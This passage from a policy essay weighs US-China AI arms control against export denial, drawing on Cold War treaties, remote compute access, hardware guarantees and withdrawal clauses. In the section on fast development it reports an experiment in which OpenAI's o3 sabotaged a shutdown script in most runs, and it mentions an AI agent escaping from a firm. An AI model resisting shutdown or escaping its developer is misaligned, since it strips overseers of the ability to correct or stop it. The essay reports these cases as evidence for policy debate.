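Rented computing power is a better thing to trade. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Washington could exempt data centres in third countries from its new limit on remote access if the centres record every large training run and report it to both governments. Chinese firms would get access to good chips, inspectors would get evidence, and the United States could end the access within days if China broke the agreement.

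Beijing would dislike its companies depending on a service that an American official could switch off. The arrangement would also leave out the larger part of China's capacity, which is at home, where a secret programme would most likely be. Congress may not allow the arrangement either, since the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to restrict this kind of access. The idea is still worth trying on a small scale, because a failed trial would harm Washington much less than a sale of its best chips that went wrong.

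### The case for denial and speed

Dodge and Hochberg think any such bargain would be a mistake. They argue that the United States and China want different world orders, that AI is a means of shaping the outcome, and that a treaty would not resolve that disagreement. They add that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the obligations.

In their view, Beijing favours AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat while American firms obey. It is also behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so anything that slows everyone else helps it catch up. They also see China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a body in which Beijing would write the rules. A few months after that proposal, China was suspected of sponsoring the espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

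Dodge and Hochberg find the historical record discouraging too. Between the world wars, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. The Soviet Union and later Russia broke many of their commitments. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered, while a less scrupulous adversary kept learning about them.

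They consider AI harder to control than those weapons because one model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count. They argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, so the United States should deny its adversaries every input it can and develop its own systems as quickly as possible.

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail. His paradox is that states that might fight each other need arms control but are too hostile to agree on anything that matters, while states that trust each other enough to agree no longer need it. If Gray is right, a treaty between Washington and Beijing will be either impossible or pointless, however well its inspections are designed.

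This case is strongest on cheating that outsiders cannot see. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, much of it hidden in civilian institutes. An AI agreement that relied on trust, as that treaty did, would have the same weakness.

### Limits that enemies have kept

In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that working on restraint can improve political relations, and that better relations make more restraint possible. This is his reply to the claim that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

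The Cold War gives him some support. In January 1967, during the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson wrote secretly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that building missile defences would cost both countries a great deal without making either safer. The letter began the process that led to the SALT agreements and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Richard Nixon signed the ABM Treaty and the first SALT agreement in Moscow in May 1972, less than three weeks after he had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet ships were docked. The two governments were enemies, but they still agreed to limits on missile defence that mattered.

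Arms control agreements sometimes survived Soviet cheating. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the ABM Treaty. American satellites found it, the United States complained for years, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to tear it down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew while Russia was complying. The United States later left the nuclear deal with Iran while Iran was complying. As Perkovich puts it, Russia has tended to cheat and the United States has tended to withdraw. A Chinese official could argue against trusting American commitments about as easily as Dodge and Hochberg argue against trusting Chinese ones.

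India and Pakistan have kept a limited agreement despite hostile relations. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and to exchange lists of them. They have exchanged the lists every year since 1992, including in 1999, when they fought the Kargil war. The pact has probably survived because it requires little of them.

Versailles is a weaker precedent than it appears because the winners imposed limits on Germany without accepting equal ones themselves, so Germany gained almost nothing by complying (in the compliance condition, c was barely above r). It still shows that detecting violations is useless if nobody responds. The record of later Cold War agreements counts against the claim that treaties left Washington ignorant, since they gave American inspectors access to Soviet missile bases they could not otherwise have entered.

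Gray's paradox is therefore too strong, though it contains some truth. The American and Soviet arsenals fell from roughly 31,000 and 40,000 warheads to about 4,000 strategic warheads each, but most of the cuts came after Cold War tensions had begun to ease. While relations were hostile, the superpowers mainly agreed to ceilings, bans on things neither badly wanted, and ways of avoiding accidents. Those agreements are a reasonable guide to what Washington and Beijing could achieve now.

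### What denial has and has not achieved

Export controls have slowed Chinese developers. Remler says some leaders of China's top laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power, and a few think they may never catch the Americans. Bessent believes Chinese chips are many years behind. No arms control agreement has limited anyone's AI, so export controls have the better record so far.

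However, Chinese open-weight models remain within months of the leading American ones. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. Business Standard reports the claim, which no official finding has confirmed. Whatever the exact numbers, smuggling and renting chips have clearly weakened the controls. Denying China chips also gives it no reason to restrain the capabilities it still develops or to keep them from others.

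Scharre and Lamberth note that controls on key parts of the supply chain have a longer-term drawback. They can keep production concentrated among a few suppliers, which makes later limits easier to enforce, but they can also push the excluded country to build its own industry, as China is trying to do. If it succeeds, it no longer needs other countries' permission to obtain the controlled goods.

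Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a half-life of five to ten years for the Western advantage, which would leave 50 to 71 per cent of it after five years and 25 to 50 per cent after ten. A shrinking advantage is worth most to a negotiator early on. It is doubtful that the United States could gain a decisive lead, or that China would wait quietly for it to do so. A supporter of denial would have to assume both to argue that the United States needs to stay ahead only until its lead is decisive.

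Developing AI quickly has its own risk. If AI systems resist control, the country that develops them fastest will meet the problem first and have the least time to solve it. As evidence that models are acting to protect themselves, Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. However, the model is old and the test was artificial.

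Denial and an agreement are also more compatible than either camp suggests. The United States can keep its controls while it negotiates, and the threat of keeping them gives China a reason to talk. The two policies conflict when American officials present the controls as permanent, because China then can't expect to get them lifted by accepting limits.

### Graduated responses

Threatening to end an agreement is a poor response to a small breach. With the values used above, a state that leaves gets 1 each quarter instead of 3, a loss of 2. If the breach lowers its payoff by only 0.2, the threat is not believable, and a rival can cheat a little at a time.

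A series of smaller penalties would solve part of this problem. If a country missed a declaration, the other could demand an explanation in a private commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under SALT I. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, inspectors could visit the site by a fixed date. If many chips were missing, the country might lose its rented computing power within days. The injured state would resume its own training runs only if it found a forbidden run in progress or was refused an inspection. Gan finds this last threat believable when recovering a state's position is worth the added cost and danger, but that is an assumption about governments' preferences. Sabotage, as under mutual assured AI malfunction, would be a further step towards war.

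The deadlines would have to be much shorter than in nuclear diplomacy, because a training run can end in weeks. The argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted about six years, which was tolerable because one radar could not decide a war.

Changing the agreement is sometimes a better response to a breach than imposing a penalty. Perkovich observes that a state may cheat because the balance of power has shifted against it since it signed, which may be how Russia saw the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. AI would make such shifts faster. A yearly review of thresholds and chip allowances would give a disadvantaged state a legal way to complain, but it would also let each side try to reopen the bargain every year.

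Hardware could in principle enforce some rules without waiting for governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done and make it follow agreed rules. To prevent a hidden back door, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed.

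Inspectors would also take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered ones. But no such system yet exists at scale, and it would not cover chips already in use. Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. Neither government is likely to install such a device until its own engineers have had years to attack it.

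### Withdrawal clauses

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that threatened the member's supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 after years of violations.

A lawful exit can make cheating less attractive. A state that gives notice warns its rival, so both start racing on the same day and the departing state does not benefit from cheating first. This works only if inspections continue until the notice expires. The agreement should also forbid members from assembling undeclared clusters during the notice period, since a state ready to begin a large training run as soon as the limits ended could still gain a head start.

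American politics makes the exit clause more worrying for Beijing. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and Perkovich notes that presidents have often won that support by promising to fund other weapons. A less formal agreement avoids the need for such promises, but the next president can drop it. Beijing would therefore want benefits that are hard to take back, such as chips it owns, while Washington would want benefits it can withdraw after a breach, such as rented computing power. One compromise would be to deliver chips in small, scheduled batches, each after a period of verified compliance.

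Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy suggested an easier start in a 2023 paper for RSIS. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each declare that AI will have no role in commanding their nuclear weapons, and the Council would endorse the declarations in a resolution. He admits that states can ignore such resolutions. A declaration alone is also hard to verify and easy to revoke, so the proposal would set a public standard and leave enforcement for later.

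### Firms as enforcers and as opponents

Governments would have to enforce most of an AI agreement through companies, which own the chips and do the training. The November rule on rented computing already relies on suppliers to check a data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the American companies exempt from the new country licences must report every month. The parties to an agreement could use the same reports to count chips, if the US government were willing to share some of the results.

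Even a modest channel for sharing AI incidents between the two governments depends on companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI firms report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. Without domestic reporting, a government might not learn that an AI agent had escaped from one of its firms until the country the agent attacked told it.

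Companies also shape the rules they will have to follow. In December 2025 American lawmakers left limits on chip sales to China out of a defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against export controls, according to Pakistan Today. Its competitor AMD was willing to pay the US government 15 per cent on certain sales to China, which would give the government a financial interest in the trade it was supposed to restrict. Chip makers would probably support an agreement that reopened the Chinese market and oppose one that capped their output.

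Dodge and Hochberg are right that the American and Chinese legal systems would treat firms differently. An American company that broke the rules would risk prosecution, leaks to the press and lawsuits. A Chinese company would mainly have to worry about its own government, which might punish the breach or might have ordered it. Chinese companies' reports would therefore be weaker evidence than American ones. An agreement would need inspectors and chip records that did not depend on either government's honesty, and American firms would have to accept the same inspections at home.
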